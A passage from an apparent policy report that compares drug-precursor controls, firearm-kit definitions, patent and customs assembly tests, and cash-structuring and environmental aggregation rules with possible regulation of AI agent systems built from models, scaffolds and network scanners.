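| Comparison | Before and after one sudden event | States with limits and states without them, month by month |
| Price | Tripled, then returned to its old level within four months | No clear change |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Possibly a slight rise |
| Evidence of use | Related hospital admissions fell 50% and treatment admissions 35% | No clear change in workplace or hospital drug tests |
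| Crime | Felony methamphetamine arrests fell 50%, with no substantial fall in property or violent crime | No clear change in drug arrests |

The 1995 operation was a large but short-lived success. Within eighteen months, purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels. Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the initial effect to a highly concentrated supply of ingredients and doubt that governments could repeat it for cocaine or heroin. Shostack quotes this passage in *It's hard to change a market*.

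The retail study has a stronger design, because states introduced their limits at different times. Dobkin and colleagues used data from January 2002 to March 2008 to compare changes in states that had just introduced limits with changes elsewhere, allowing for each state's own trend. The comparison separates the effect of the limits from national trends, which matters because the number of laboratories was already falling before most states acted.

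Police discovered about 36% fewer laboratories because of the limits, or roughly five fewer a month in the average state, which had been finding fourteen. Discoveries fell by 32% for laboratories that could make less than two ounces at a time, 54% for those that could make two to eight ounces, and 22% for larger ones, though the last drop could be due to chance. The study's figures cover only laboratories that police found, so if the logbooks helped police find more of them, the true fall was larger.

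Production capacity within a state fell by about a quarter, yet Dobkin and colleagues found no evidence that people used less of the drug. They think supplies from elsewhere, mainly Mexico, filled the gap. Official estimates for 2004 support this, since they attributed only about 35% of US consumption to domestic laboratories that could make less than ten pounds. A quarter of that is about 9% of consumption, which importers could probably replace. A temporary fall of that size would also have been hard to detect in the drug tests.

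The limits still had benefits. Small laboratories catch fire and leave toxic waste in homes, so closing them helps the neighbours even if drug use stays the same. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker similarly find that stricter laws requiring a prescription for the medicines can reduce the number of small laboratories but probably won't have much effect on use. D'Este, however, links the retail limits to lower crime, so the wider effects are still in dispute.

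For AI, the 1995 case supports controls on components with few suppliers, such as leading models and the most advanced chips. But drug makers need new ingredients for every batch, while an assembler needs to download a model only once. Even a complete interruption in the supply of models would therefore affect only newcomers. Rented computing power is more like cold medicine, because the assembler has to keep buying it.

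### Designer precursors

Some producers switch to a chemical that isn't listed instead of looking for another source of a listed one. Designer precursors are close chemical relatives of controlled chemicals, made specifically to get round the controls, and they usually have no recognised legitimate use. In the year to November 2024, governments used an INCB system to share reports of more than 500 incidents involving precursors and equipment. The incidents involved 147 chemicals, of which only 18 were under international control.

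The 12% figure counts kinds of chemical, not tonnes, so it doesn't show how much of the illegal trade the treaty covers. It does show that many alternatives are in circulation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributes this to criminals' ability to "tweak some molecules", often faster than officials can list the new version.

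INCB keeps a surveillance list of chemicals outside the treaty's tables, and governments can voluntarily exchange notices about shipments of them. According to INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted*, only governments can see this list. Secrecy avoids giving illicit drug producers a catalogue of alternatives, but it also prevents honest chemical companies from checking their products against the list. A public list of software that had helped in network attacks would give attackers a similar catalogue, and anyone could download the software on it.

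### Listing a whole family

In March 2024 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs tried to anticipate what producers would use next. Along with two fentanyl precursors, it listed 16 designer precursors from two closely related series, none of which had a known legitimate use. INCB proposed putting most of them in footnotes to the parent chemicals, so that each group appears together. The decision took effect on 3 December 2024, more than eight months after the vote, and brought the number of chemicals controlled under the treaty to 51.

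This was listing by family only in a limited sense, because the UN still named each of the 16. A broader rule describes a basic molecule and the changes to it that are also controlled. If a chemist could change the molecule in three places, and the law covers five possible changes at each place as well as no change, one sentence covers 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 chemicals, including some that nobody has made yet.

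China's control of fentanyl-type drugs as a class in 2019 gives some evidence of what such a rule can achieve. China had been the source of 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that US authorities seized from shipments in 2016 and 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). By March 2025, according to the State Department, almost none had come directly from China since the change. But traffickers began to ship ingredients to Mexico and make the drug there. The class rule worked on the finished product but moved the problem to its ingredients, seven of which were under international control by January 2026.

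The European Union currently lists precursors one at a time. EUDA (2026), the EU's drugs agency, describes a regulation that added nine of them from 18 September 2026, after the agency had assessed each chemical's uses and risks. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would let the EU list groups, and would create a separate category for designer precursors with these rules:

- a general ban on trade, possession and use
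- an exception for small amounts in research, if the user notifies the authorities first
- a licence for larger amounts or any other legitimate use

The Commission considered even broader families but rejected them, partly because some member states doubted that they could screen so many chemicals. Companies had asked for an identification number for every banned chemical so that they could check their stock by computer. A family rule makes this harder because somebody has to decide whether a new chemical fits the description. Under the proposal, EUDA would maintain a public database to help companies work out whether a chemical belongs to a listed family.

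The European Commission estimates that the designer precursor rules would raise enforcement costs by about 10% and cost companies a one-time €7.7 million, but it expects simpler procedures for ordinary trade to save about €25 million a year. The proposal was still before Parliament in June 2026, and the new rules would start to apply only after a further three years (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Meanwhile, the UN continues to list substances individually. Its Commission on Narcotic Drugs placed three finished drugs under international control in March 2026 (UNODC, *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session*, 2026).

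A family rule would suit modified AI models fairly well, because a law could name one set of published weights and cover the thousands of fine-tuned versions that can descend from it. It would suit scaffolds badly, because two programmers can write loops that do the same job without sharing a line of code. The general ban on designer precursors is also easy to defend because these chemicals, unlike scaffolds or network scanners, have almost no legitimate buyers.

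### Explosives precursors: licences and suspicious sales

Household chemicals that people can turn into explosives have millions of legitimate buyers, so the EU needed a different approach for them. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, divides these chemicals into two lists.

Members of the public may not buy or possess chemicals on the restricted list above a stated concentration. For some of these chemicals, a country can issue licences up to a second, higher limit. Hydrogen peroxide, a common bleach and disinfectant, has a first limit of 12% and a second of 35%. Anyone can buy a weak solution in a pharmacy, but a private buyer who wants 20% needs a licence. The authorities consider whether the applicant has a real need or a criminal record, and whether a weaker product would do. Professional users don't need a licence, but they must identify themselves and explain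 their business and intended use.

Chemicals on the other list stay on open sale. For both lists, shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours. A transaction may be suspicious if, for example, the customer can't explain the intended use, refuses to show identification, insists on an unusual method of payment, or buys in quantities, concentrations or combinations that are uncommon for legitimate use. Because combinations count, a seller can report two ordinary purchases that are worrying only together. But a customer who buys the two chemicals from different sellers will probably avoid this check.

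Such a report helped stop a bomb plot in Britain in 2004, long before the regulation. Staff at a London storage company told police about 600 kilograms of fertiliser in a rented unit. Police secretly replaced it with a harmless substance, and a court later convicted five men of planning a bomb attack. The security services were already watching some of the group, so the report wasn't the only reason the plot failed. Attacks like this are too rare for the state-by-state comparison that was possible for drug laboratories, and no comparable estimate exists of how many the EU regulation has prevented.

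The storage company was in much the same position as the assembler's cloud provider. It had supplied none of the ingredients and had no duty to understand chemistry, but it rented out the space where they were combined. Unlike most cloud companies, it had staff who could see what the customer was storing.

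## Kits and parts treated as the finished article

Some laws leave most parts unregulated but treat a sufficiently complete set of them as the finished product, even if nobody has assembled it. Lawmakers usually do this when sellers avoid a rule by leaving the last step to the customer. Firearms, patent and customs law each have their own tests for when a set is complete enough.

### Firearm definitions that mention parts

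The US National Firearms Act of 1934 taxes certain weapons and requires their registration, including machine guns, silencers and rifles with barrels under 16 inches. Its definitions, in section 5845 of the Internal Revenue Code, treat parts differently for each weapon.

The machine gun definition is the broadest. It includes "any combination of parts from which a machinegun can be assembled" if one person possesses or controls them. The clause applies whatever the person means to do with the parts, and even if they are in different places. For "destructive devices" such as bombs and grenades, a combination counts only if someone designed or intended it for converting something into such a device and the device can readily be assembled from it. The rifle definition doesn't mention combinations of parts.

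Two appeals courts interpreted an earlier definition of "silencer" to cover complete kits, so sellers evaded it by offering incomplete ones. Congress responded in 1986 by extending the definition to combinations of parts intended for making a silencer, and to any single part intended only for that use.

### Parts that also have a lawful use

In 1985 Thompson/Center Arms made a pistol and a kit for converting it into a rifle. The act didn't restrict the rifle if it was assembled with the kit's 21-inch barrel, but did if it was assembled with the pistol's own 10-inch barrel, which made it a short-barrelled rifle. The federal firearms bureau, now called ATF, told the company that the pistol and kit together already counted as the restricted weapon. The company paid the $200 tax on one set and sued for a refund.

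The Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four in *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992), but the opinions on FindLaw show that the five justices in the majority disagreed about why. Justice Souter, writing for three of them, relied on the act's definition of "make", which includes "manufacturing" and "otherwise producing" as well as "putting together". The first two terms would be redundant if a rifle were made only at final assembly. Souter concluded that a set of parts counts as a restricted weapon before assembly if its only useful purpose is to make one, and that the same is true of an ordinary gun packaged with parts whose only use is to convert it into a restricted weapon.

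But this set had an obvious lawful use, since some buyers wanted both a pistol and a full-length rifle. Souter found the statute ambiguous on that point. Because violations could lead to prison, he applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused.

Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, would have gone further. He argued that unassembled rifle parts did not clearly count, whatever their uses, because Congress had mentioned combinations of parts for machine guns, silencers and destructive devices but not for rifles. He also thought the company's intention mattered, and the company had carved a warning into the stock that federal law prohibited use with a short barrel. Souter replied that nobody should escape liability by carving a warning into a gun.

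The four dissenters, led by Justice White, thought it was enough that the package contained everything needed for a restricted rifle. White objected that the Court had closed one loophole and opened another, because a seller could now escape the law by including parts for building something legal as well.

White's objection is sound where a seller adds a part just to create an excuse. Applied to software, though, his rule would cover anyone who had the assembler's model, scaffold and scanner on one computer, including a bank's security staff. Souter's test would cover almost nobody, because even the complete system has a lawful use: its owner could test their own network with it.

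### Kits that are nearly finished

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires dealers in ordinary guns to get a licence, keep sales records and check buyers' backgrounds, and manufacturers to mark each gun with a serial number. It applies to any weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also treats a gun's frame or receiver, which houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm on its own.

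Some companies sold kits of unfinished parts without serial numbers or background checks, arguing that a kit wasn't a firearm. Police forces asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 ATF adopted a rule applying the act to kits that buyers could readily complete.

The US Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch explained that, to be covered, a kit must already be a "weapon" and be readily convertible into a working gun. A kit can be a weapon before assembly because people often call an unfinished object by the name of the finished one when its purpose is clear. For example, someone who has just bought a table from IKEA calls it a table while it is still in the box. Gorsuch's main example was a kit whose name, "Buy Build Shoot", left little doubt about its purpose.

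To decide what "readily" means, Gorsuch compared the Buy Build Shoot kit with starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events and which the act expressly counts as weapons. An earlier court had found that a person without specialised knowledge could convert a starter gun in less than an hour. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit completed it in 21 minutes, so it could be made into a working gun at least as readily as a starter gun could. ATF also considers the skill and equipment required, and whether any missing parts are easy to get.

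The Court did not set a maximum assembly time or a minimum number of parts. The challengers had argued that the act could never cover a kit or an unfinished frame, so a few clear examples were enough to defeat that argument. Gorsuch accepted that some kits would be too incomplete to count, just as a heap of sand stops being a heap if enough grains are removed. ATF conceded that it couldn't regulate triggers or barrels sold separately.

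Thomas dissented, on much the same grounds Scalia had given in 1992. He argued that Congress had written "combination of parts" into other definitions but left it out of this one, and that a person can't fight with a box of unfinished pieces. He also objected that, under ATF's rule, tools or marketing materials sold with an unfinished receiver could turn it into a regulated one. The majority left that question for a later case. Justice Alito agreed that the act covered the most complete products, but was not convinced that a few clear examples were enough to uphold the whole rule.

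Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, worried about sellers who could not tell whether the law covered their kits. He was partly reassured because most of the relevant offences require proof that the seller knew the conduct was unlawful. Justice Sotomayor replied that a manufacturer in doubt can ask ATF to classify a product before selling it.

A readiness test would be less stable for software than for guns. A coding model can now write a simple scaffold in minutes, and METR found such scaffolds about as good as commercial ones. If "readily" meant less than an hour's work by an unskilled person, nearly every capable open-weight model would count as an almost finished agent. As coding models improved, the test would cover more software each year, even if its wording stayed the same.

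The requirement that a kit already be a weapon would limit this expansion, because a general-purpose language model has no single obvious function. A company that sold a model, an attack scanner and setup instructions together under a name like Buy Build Shoot would probably meet both requirements. The assembler in the running example never buys a kit, so there is no seller to regulate.

### A shrimp machine in three boxes

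Laitram Corporation owned patents on machines that remove the veins from shrimp. The machines' elements were ordinary and included a sloping trough, blades, jets of water and punched metal sheets from a catalogue. Laitram could patent the machines only because the combination was new.

Courts had barred a competitor, Deepsouth, from making or selling its own version in the United States, so Deepsouth planned to ship the parts to foreign customers in three boxes. The machine weighed 1¾ tons, but a customer could assemble it in less than an hour, and Deepsouth charged the same price as for an assembled machine. The company's president told a Brazilian customer that two parts had to stay unassembled until they reached Brazil.

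An appeals court ruled against Deepsouth. The court feared that manufacturers would otherwise evade patents with schemes "as simple as omitting an important screw", according to Patently-O's *Exporting Patents* (2022). The Supreme Court reversed the ruling five to four in *Deepsouth Packing Co. v. Laitram Corp.* (1972). It held that a patent on a combination protects only the "operable assembly of the whole", which did not exist until the machine was abroad. Suppliers of specially made parts could also be liable under patent law, but only if somebody infringed the patent directly, and assembling the machine in Brazil did not infringe a US patent.

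White wrote the majority opinion in *Deepsouth*, 20 years before he argued in *Thompson/Center* that unassembled parts were a rifle. The two positions can be reconciled because the firearms statute defined "make" broadly, while earlier patent cases had consistently required an assembled machine.

Congress closed the gap in 1984 by adding section 271(f) to the patent statute. Harness IP's *The Song says 2 out of 3 Ain’t Bad* reproduces its first paragraph, under which a company infringes a patent if:

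- it supplies "all or a substantial portion" of an invention's components from the United States without fully combining them
- it does so in a way that actively induces someone to combine them abroad
- the same combination would infringe the patent if it took place in the United States

A second paragraph can cover a single component if the supplier knows it was specially made or adapted for the invention and intends someone to combine it abroad. Like the "specially designed" test in export law, this paragraph excludes ordinary goods with substantial other uses.

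### One component out of five

The new wording left open how many components make up a "substantial portion". Life Technologies supplied an enzyme from the United States to a factory in Britain, which packed it with four other components into a genetic testing kit, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Promega sued for patent infringement. An appeals court accepted that one component could be enough if it was important, and the kit couldn't work without the enzyme.

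The Supreme Court disagreed in 2017 by seven votes to none. Demers and Nemec explain in *US Supreme Court Holds That Exporting One Component of Invention Abroad* (2017) that the Court treated "substantial portion" as a matter of quantity and rejected the appeals court's search for a "main" or "major" component. One component out of five was therefore not enough, however important, but the Court did not decide how many would be. The Federalist Society's *Life Technologies Corp. v. Promega Corp.* (2017) reports that Justice Alito pointed this out in a separate opinion.

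Almost every part of a working combination is essential, which is a good argument for counting components. If being essential were enough, the maker of the kit's plainest chemical could be liable along with the maker of the enzyme. But the count depends on how we divide the product. If we count the assembler's model, scaffold, scanner and computing power as four components, the model's developer supplies 25% of them. If we count each of the scanner's 30 modules separately, the developer supplies one of 33 components, or about 3%, of the same system.

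With software, it can also be unclear whether anyone has supplied a component. In *Microsoft Corp. v. AT&T Corp.* (2007), Microsoft had sent master copies of Windows abroad, where computer manufacturers copied the software and installed the copies. The Supreme Court held that Microsoft had not supplied those copies from the United States, because the manufacturers had made them abroad, and left it to Congress to change the law. By the same reasoning, a developer that sends one copy of a model's weights to a foreign website might not have supplied the thousands of copies people make from it. A law on AI components would need to define supply more broadly to cover those copies.

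### What counts as the finished article at customs

Customs officers face a simpler version of the problem whenever a product has a higher tariff than its parts. Most countries classify goods under the Harmonized System, an international list maintained by the World Customs Organization. Its General Rule of Interpretation 2(a) treats an incomplete or unfinished article as the finished one if it has the finished article's "essential character" when presented to customs. The rule also covers complete articles that arrive unassembled.

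Customs officers would normally classify a bicycle without its saddle as a bicycle, and also a complete one packed flat in a box, but not a box of saddles. For cases in between, they have to consider what the missing parts do and how important they are. The Supreme Court refused to make a similar judgement about importance in *Promega*. Under the official notes to the rule, the complexity of the assembly doesn't matter, as long as the parts need no work beyond assembly. A kit that takes an expert three days to put together can therefore count as the finished article for customs purposes, though it might fail ATF's readiness test.

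The words "as presented" are the rule's main limitation, because customs officers classify what is in front of them. An importer who brings in frames in March and wheels in April has generally imported frames and wheels rather than bicycles. A rule on essential character would likewise do little about the assembler, whose components never arrive together. If they did, the model would be the component most likely to give the system its essential character, but officials might reach the same conclusion about a harmless office agent built on the same model.

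### The EU's 60% and 25% tests

Anti-dumping duties are extra tariffs on goods that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices. A company can try to avoid them by importing parts and assembling the product itself. In the 1980s the European Community accused Japanese manufacturers of doing this in "screwdriver plants" and adopted a rule against the practice.

The current version, in Article 13 (*Circumvention*) of the EU's basic anti-dumping regulation, lets the Commission extend the duty to an assembly operation if:

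- the operation started or grew substantially after the anti-dumping investigation began, or just before, and uses parts from the country subject to the duty
- those parts make up at least 60% of the total value of the product's parts
- the value added to them during assembly is no more than 25% of the manufacturing cost
- the assembled product undermines the effect of the duty, and there is evidence of dumping

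Suppose the EU puts a duty on bicycles from one country, and a company soon opens an assembly plant inside the EU. Each bicycle uses €200 of parts, including €130 of parts from that country. Assembly costs €40, all of which we count as value added to the imported parts. The imported share is 130/200 = 65%, above 60%. The value added is 40/(200 + 40) = 16.7% of the manufacturing cost, below 25%. The operation meets both numerical conditions.

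The company could escape by buying €15 more of its parts elsewhere, which would reduce the imported share to 115/200 = 57.5%. It could also do more of the manufacturing itself. If it added €70 of value instead of €40, the value-added share would be 70/270 = 25.9%, and the operation would be exempt even with 65% of its parts from the targeted country.

Neither change would concern the EU much, because each moves some production out of the country accused of dumping. A legislature worried about danger would be less satisfied, because the system is just as capable with an equivalent scanner from another supplier.

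Value is also hard to measure when components are free. If the assembler pays nothing for the model or the scanner and $10,000 for programming and computing time, the model makes up 0% of the system's value at market prices. At the earlier estimate of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, training the model with 8×10^24 FLOP would cost about $8 million. If the model is valued at that cost, its share rises to 99.9%.

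A recent ruling also limits the test. In April 2023 the Commission extended a duty on Indonesian stainless steel coils to coils from Türkiye. A Turkish company, Çolakoğlu Metalurji, challenged the extension, and the EU's General Court annulled it on 4 March 2026, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *EU General Court Annuls Anti-Circumvention Extension* (2026). Turkish plants had rolled steel slabs into coils, a process with only one input. In the Court's view, an assembly operation requires combining several parts, according to Fidal's *Anti-dumping and anti-circumvention*.

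An AI law based on assembly could have the same gap. Connecting a model to a scanner combines two components, but fine-tuning the model to do the scanner's job might count as processing a single input. The law would need a separate rule for modified models, even if both methods produced the same capability.

### Who has to hold the parts

The tests differ in what they measure and whose conduct they examine. The last column of the table shows what happens when unrelated suppliers each provide one ordinary component.

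| Test | When parts count as the whole | What must come together | Unrelated suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun definition | Someone could assemble the weapon from them | All the necessary parts, under one person's control | Applies to the person who collects the parts |
| *Thompson/Center*, Souter's opinion | They have no useful purpose except to make the restricted weapon | The whole set, in one person's hands | Fails if the set has a lawful use |
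| *VanDerStok* | Their purpose is clear and completion is quick and easy | A nearly complete kit, usually from one seller | Fails because nobody sells a kit |
| Section 271(f)(1) | They are a large enough share by number, and the supplier induces the combination | More than one component from one supplier, and perhaps nearly all | Fails if each supplies one component |
| Customs rule 2(a) | They have the essential character of the finished article | The parts, as presented to customs | Usually fails if parts arrive separately |
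| EU assembly test | They meet the 60% and 25% tests and the other conditions | The parts, in one assembly operation | Can apply if the parts come from the targeted country |

Tests that focus on a seller or a shipment don't cover the assembler. The machine gun definition and the EU assembly test can work with any number of suppliers because they apply where the parts come together. The machine gun wording would be particularly well suited to regulating the assembler, since "control" could include computers that the assembler rents but doesn't possess.

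A rule this broad is tolerable for machine guns because few people have a good reason to own a complete set of parts. It would be harder to justify for AI, since many people have a good reason to keep a language model and a network scanner on the same computer. A legislature could borrow the word "intended" from the destructive device definition, and prosecutors could then rely on evidence such as a list of target networks or messages about a planned intrusion. But they would first have to learn that the combination existed. Police sometimes find gun parts while searching a house, but they have much less reason to search the computer of someone who has downloaded a few common programs.

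An agent can also collect its own parts. If the assembler gives it internet access and permission to install software, the agent can download the scanner when needed and delete it afterwards. The assembler would then have a complete set for only a few minutes, probably during the attack.

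## Aggregation rules for split activities

Most rules on kits examine what one person or shipment contains at one moment, so people can avoid them by never having everything together. An aggregation rule adds up separate acts, amounts or owners and compares the total with a threshold. Anyone who drafts one has to settle four questions:

- What does the rule add up?
- Whose acts does it combine?
- Over what period or area?
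- Who can see the total?

Aggregation rules add up the parts of a split activity and apply a limit to the total, which may be measured in dollars, hectares, tons of pollution or, in chip export rules, computing power. It is easy to neglect the question of who will track that total. Before shops shared a register, for example, a buyer could exceed the 30-day limit on cold medicine by going to several shops.

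### Ten thousand dollars in one day

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. The bank must include all its US branches. Cash paid in and cash paid out count separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 stays under the threshold. Night and weekend deposits count towards the next business day. If a shop makes deposits of $4,000 each on Friday night, Sunday and Monday morning, its total for Monday is $12,000.

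Suppose a customer has $27,000 in cash.

| How the customer deposits the money | Must a bank report it? |
|---|---|
| $27,000 at once | Yes |
| $9,000 at each of three branches of one bank, on the same day | Yes, if the bank knows the deposits are for one person |
| $9,000 through each of three friends at one bank, on the same day | Yes, if the bank knows the deposits are for one person |
| $9,000 a day at one bank, for three days | No, because each day has its own total |
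| $9,000 at each of three banks, on the same day | No, because each bank has its own total |

The knowledge condition is fair to banks, which can't always tell that three strangers are working for the same person. It also means the rule works best against customers who don't try to hide.

Banks must also report suspicious activity, in many cases once it reaches $5,000, so a teller who notices the daily $9,000 deposits may report them anyway. If two banks report the same customer, the Treasury can see a pattern that neither bank could. But unlike the $10,000 report, which requires only adding up the amounts, a suspicious activity report requires someone to judge that the activity is suspicious.

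### When splitting is itself a crime

The transactions in the last two rows of the table don't trigger an automatic report. In 1986 Congress responded by making it a crime to structure transactions, which means splitting them to evade the report. Prosecutors can combine deposits made at many banks over several months, but they have to prove that the customer divided the money to evade the report.

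The Supreme Court considered how much prosecutors had to prove in the case of Waldemar Ratzlaf. In October 1988 he lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, and a week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque from a bank. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. Ratzlaf bought cheques for $9,500 each and used eight of them, worth $76,000 in total, to pay part of the debt. A jury convicted him of structuring.

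In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to reverse Ratzlaf's conviction for structuring, which means splitting cash transactions so that banks don't have to report them. The statute punished only people who violated it "willfully", and Justice Ginsburg held that this required proof that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the banks' duty to report and wanted to avoid a report. She argued that people can have fairly innocent reasons for splitting cash. Her main example was a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week, rather than a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars. She also noted that many taxpayers lawfully gave $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day to stay within the yearly limit on tax-free gifts.

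Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that ignorance of the law is normally no defence, and that anyone who arranges deposits around a reporting rule already knows the law regulates cash, so a conviction should not greatly surprise them. This argument is strong against Ratzlaf, who went from bank to bank with the rule in mind, but weaker as a general argument about fair warning, because the Treasury had considered requiring banks to tell customers about the offence but dropped the idea.

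After the ruling, the government had to drop many pending cases because agents had not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law, according to *Structuring*, a section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. People who had already been convicted also began to challenge their convictions. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence with effect from 23 September 1994, eight months after the decision, and prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant's purpose was to evade the report.

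Ginsburg's shopkeeper would therefore be guilty today, even if she earned the money lawfully and paid all her tax. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months, according to the text in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Her deposits would pass $100,000 in the sixth week.

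### Honest businesses with suspicious deposits

Internal Revenue Service (IRS) investigators pursued people like the shopkeeper, mostly by seizing their money in civil proceedings. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined 278 structuring investigations in which the source of the money was known, and found that it was legal in 91% of them (*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, 2017). The owners included jewellers, restaurants, petrol stations and scrap metal dealers. ABA Banking Journal (2017) adds that 231 of the cases involved neither illegal income nor a tax violation. Those owners forfeited $17.3 million, about $75,000 per case.

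In most cases, agents seized the money based on the pattern of deposits, without first asking the owner about it. In 54 cases the owner gave a reasonable explanation, but investigators usually didn't follow it up. The Department of Justice had encouraged "quick hits", seizures that it could settle faster than a drug or money laundering case.

Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that Richard Weber, then head of criminal investigation at the IRS, replied that the law doesn't distinguish between legal and illegal money. He was right about the statute, and the offence is so broad because the statute doesn't make that distinction. The audit covered only cases that investigators had chosen to pursue, so it can't show what share of all structurers are honest. But it does show that a pattern below a threshold is poor evidence of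 the harm the threshold is meant to detect.

In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing structured money that came from legal sources, except in exceptional circumstances. It later invited about 1,800 people to ask for their money back, and in 2019 Congress passed a law placing a similar restriction on IRS seizures.

A ban on splitting purchases of computing power would face the same difficulty. A research group might rent from three cloud companies because each has spare machines in a different week, and its records would look much like those of an assembler trying to stay under a reporting limit. The structuring offence requires proof of purpose, which helps the research group in court, but an official may still be able to suspend its accounts before then.

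The fixed $10,000 figure has also become stricter because prices have risen several times over since the 1970s. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained in June that the Treasury had not changed the figure in its latest proposal. A Senate bill would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reports that officials may act on the figure separately. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, becomes looser as training methods improve.

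### Small forests on the same bog

Environmental law more often adds up effects on a place. EU law requires member states to assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects before approving them. For many types of project, a state can set thresholds for which ones need an assessment. Ireland set its thresholds at 70 hectares for new forests, 50 for peat extraction and 100 for land reclamation.

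The forestry rule already had an aggregation clause, which counted any adjacent land the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. A landowner who planted 30 hectares a year on one bog would reach 90 hectares in the third year and need an assessment. Three neighbours who each planted 30 hectares would not need one, although the bog would lose the same area.

The European Commission took Ireland to court over this gap and others. It described 59 recent reclamation sites in the Burren, a limestone landscape rich in plants and archaeological remains. The sites covered 256 hectares, an average of just over four hectares each, and nobody had assessed any of them. At Clonfinane Bog, a company began extracting peat in 1994 on an area below the 50-hectare threshold. By 1996, when someone first asked whether an assessment was necessary, the works covered more than 50 hectares.

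In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the EU Court of Justice ruled against Ireland over its size thresholds for projects. Ireland had objected that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds, and that the 256 hectares were a tiny part of the Burren's 30,000. The Court held that the Commission could rely on the wording of the Irish rules without waiting for harm, because the purpose of the law was to prevent damage. A state that uses size thresholds must also make sure that developers can't get around the law by splitting projects, and must take account of cumulative effects. The Court added that size alone was a bad test, because even a small project can destroy a sensitive site.

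This approach suits harm that nobody planned. The farmers clearing four hectares each in the Burren were probably not coordinating, so a structuring offence would have caught none of them. But if neighbours have already planted 65 hectares, a farmer who adds six takes the total past the 70-hectare limit and may have to pay for an assessment whose cost is out of proportion to the farmer's own project. Ireland had warned that assessments could cost more than small-scale turf cutting earned. The Court suggested setting different thresholds for different kinds of project and location, which would spare some small projects but would not settle who pays when a total passes the limit.

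The three modifiers in the earlier compute example, who each stay under the EU's one-third threshold, are in much the same position as the Irish neighbours. A rule could instead add up all training on the same original weights, no matter who did it. The last modifier would then need to know what the others had done, but model weights have no equivalent of a land registry where it could check.

Ireland is still deciding how much to exempt. A consultation on new thresholds closed on 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Below those thresholds, most small housing and urban projects would need no formal screening.

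### One source of pollution or two

US air pollution law adds up a site's emissions to decide whether it needs the permits for a major source. Under the definition in the Federal Register's *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units* (2016), activities count as a single source only if they meet three conditions:

- they belong to the same industrial grouping
- they are on contiguous or adjacent properties
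- the same person, or persons under common control, control them

Suppose a site needs a major permit if it could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year. A data centre's backup generators could emit 150 tons, and the gas plant next door that powers it could emit 180. They need a major permit if regulators combine their emissions, for a total of 330 tons, but not if regulators count each separately. In *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, the law firm Jackson Walker calls whether to combine emissions a critical issue for developers.

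The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made it easier to count a data centre and the gas plant that powers it separately. EPA (2018) limited common control to cases where one company can dictate another company's decisions that affect its duties under air pollution rules. EPA's *"Adjacent" Guidance* (2019) reduced adjacency to physical proximity for every industry except oil and gas, which has its own rules. EPA had previously also considered "functional interrelatedness", meaning whether sites worked together even at a distance. If an independent company owns the gas plant and makes its own decisions about pollution, the two sites probably count separately, however much the data centre depends on the plant.

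The EPA said it changed its interpretation of control because the earlier one could produce inconsistent and impractical results. This reasoning has some merit, because a company can't easily answer for emissions it has no power to reduce. The National Tribal Air Association's *Draft Guidance Interpreting Adjacent Fact Sheet* (2018) objected that the narrower meaning of "adjacent" would make it easier for industry to get around the Clean Air Act. Both changes still appear in the EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, updated in October 2026.

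Operators can also try to avoid regulation by splitting an activity over time. The EPA has lighter rules for gas turbines in temporary use, meaning less than 24 months. An operator could in theory run a series of temporary turbines for ten years, so the rules forbid replacing one with another to avoid the permitting requirement, according to the law firm Clark Hill. At least one data centre operator faces a lawsuit for relying on the temporary category.

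Physical distance would be a useless test for an agent system, since a model in Virginia can run a scanner in Germany without much delay. The functional test that the EPA abandoned would fit better, because it concerns whether the parts work together. But it would be harder to apply to software than to factories, because most online services depend on many others and an official would have to decide which of those connections matter.

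### Facts that become secret together

Information may not come in quantities that a rule can add up. An air base's fuel order, its hotel bookings for visiting crews and a notice closing nearby airspace might each be unclassified, but someone who reads all three together might work out the date of a secret exercise.

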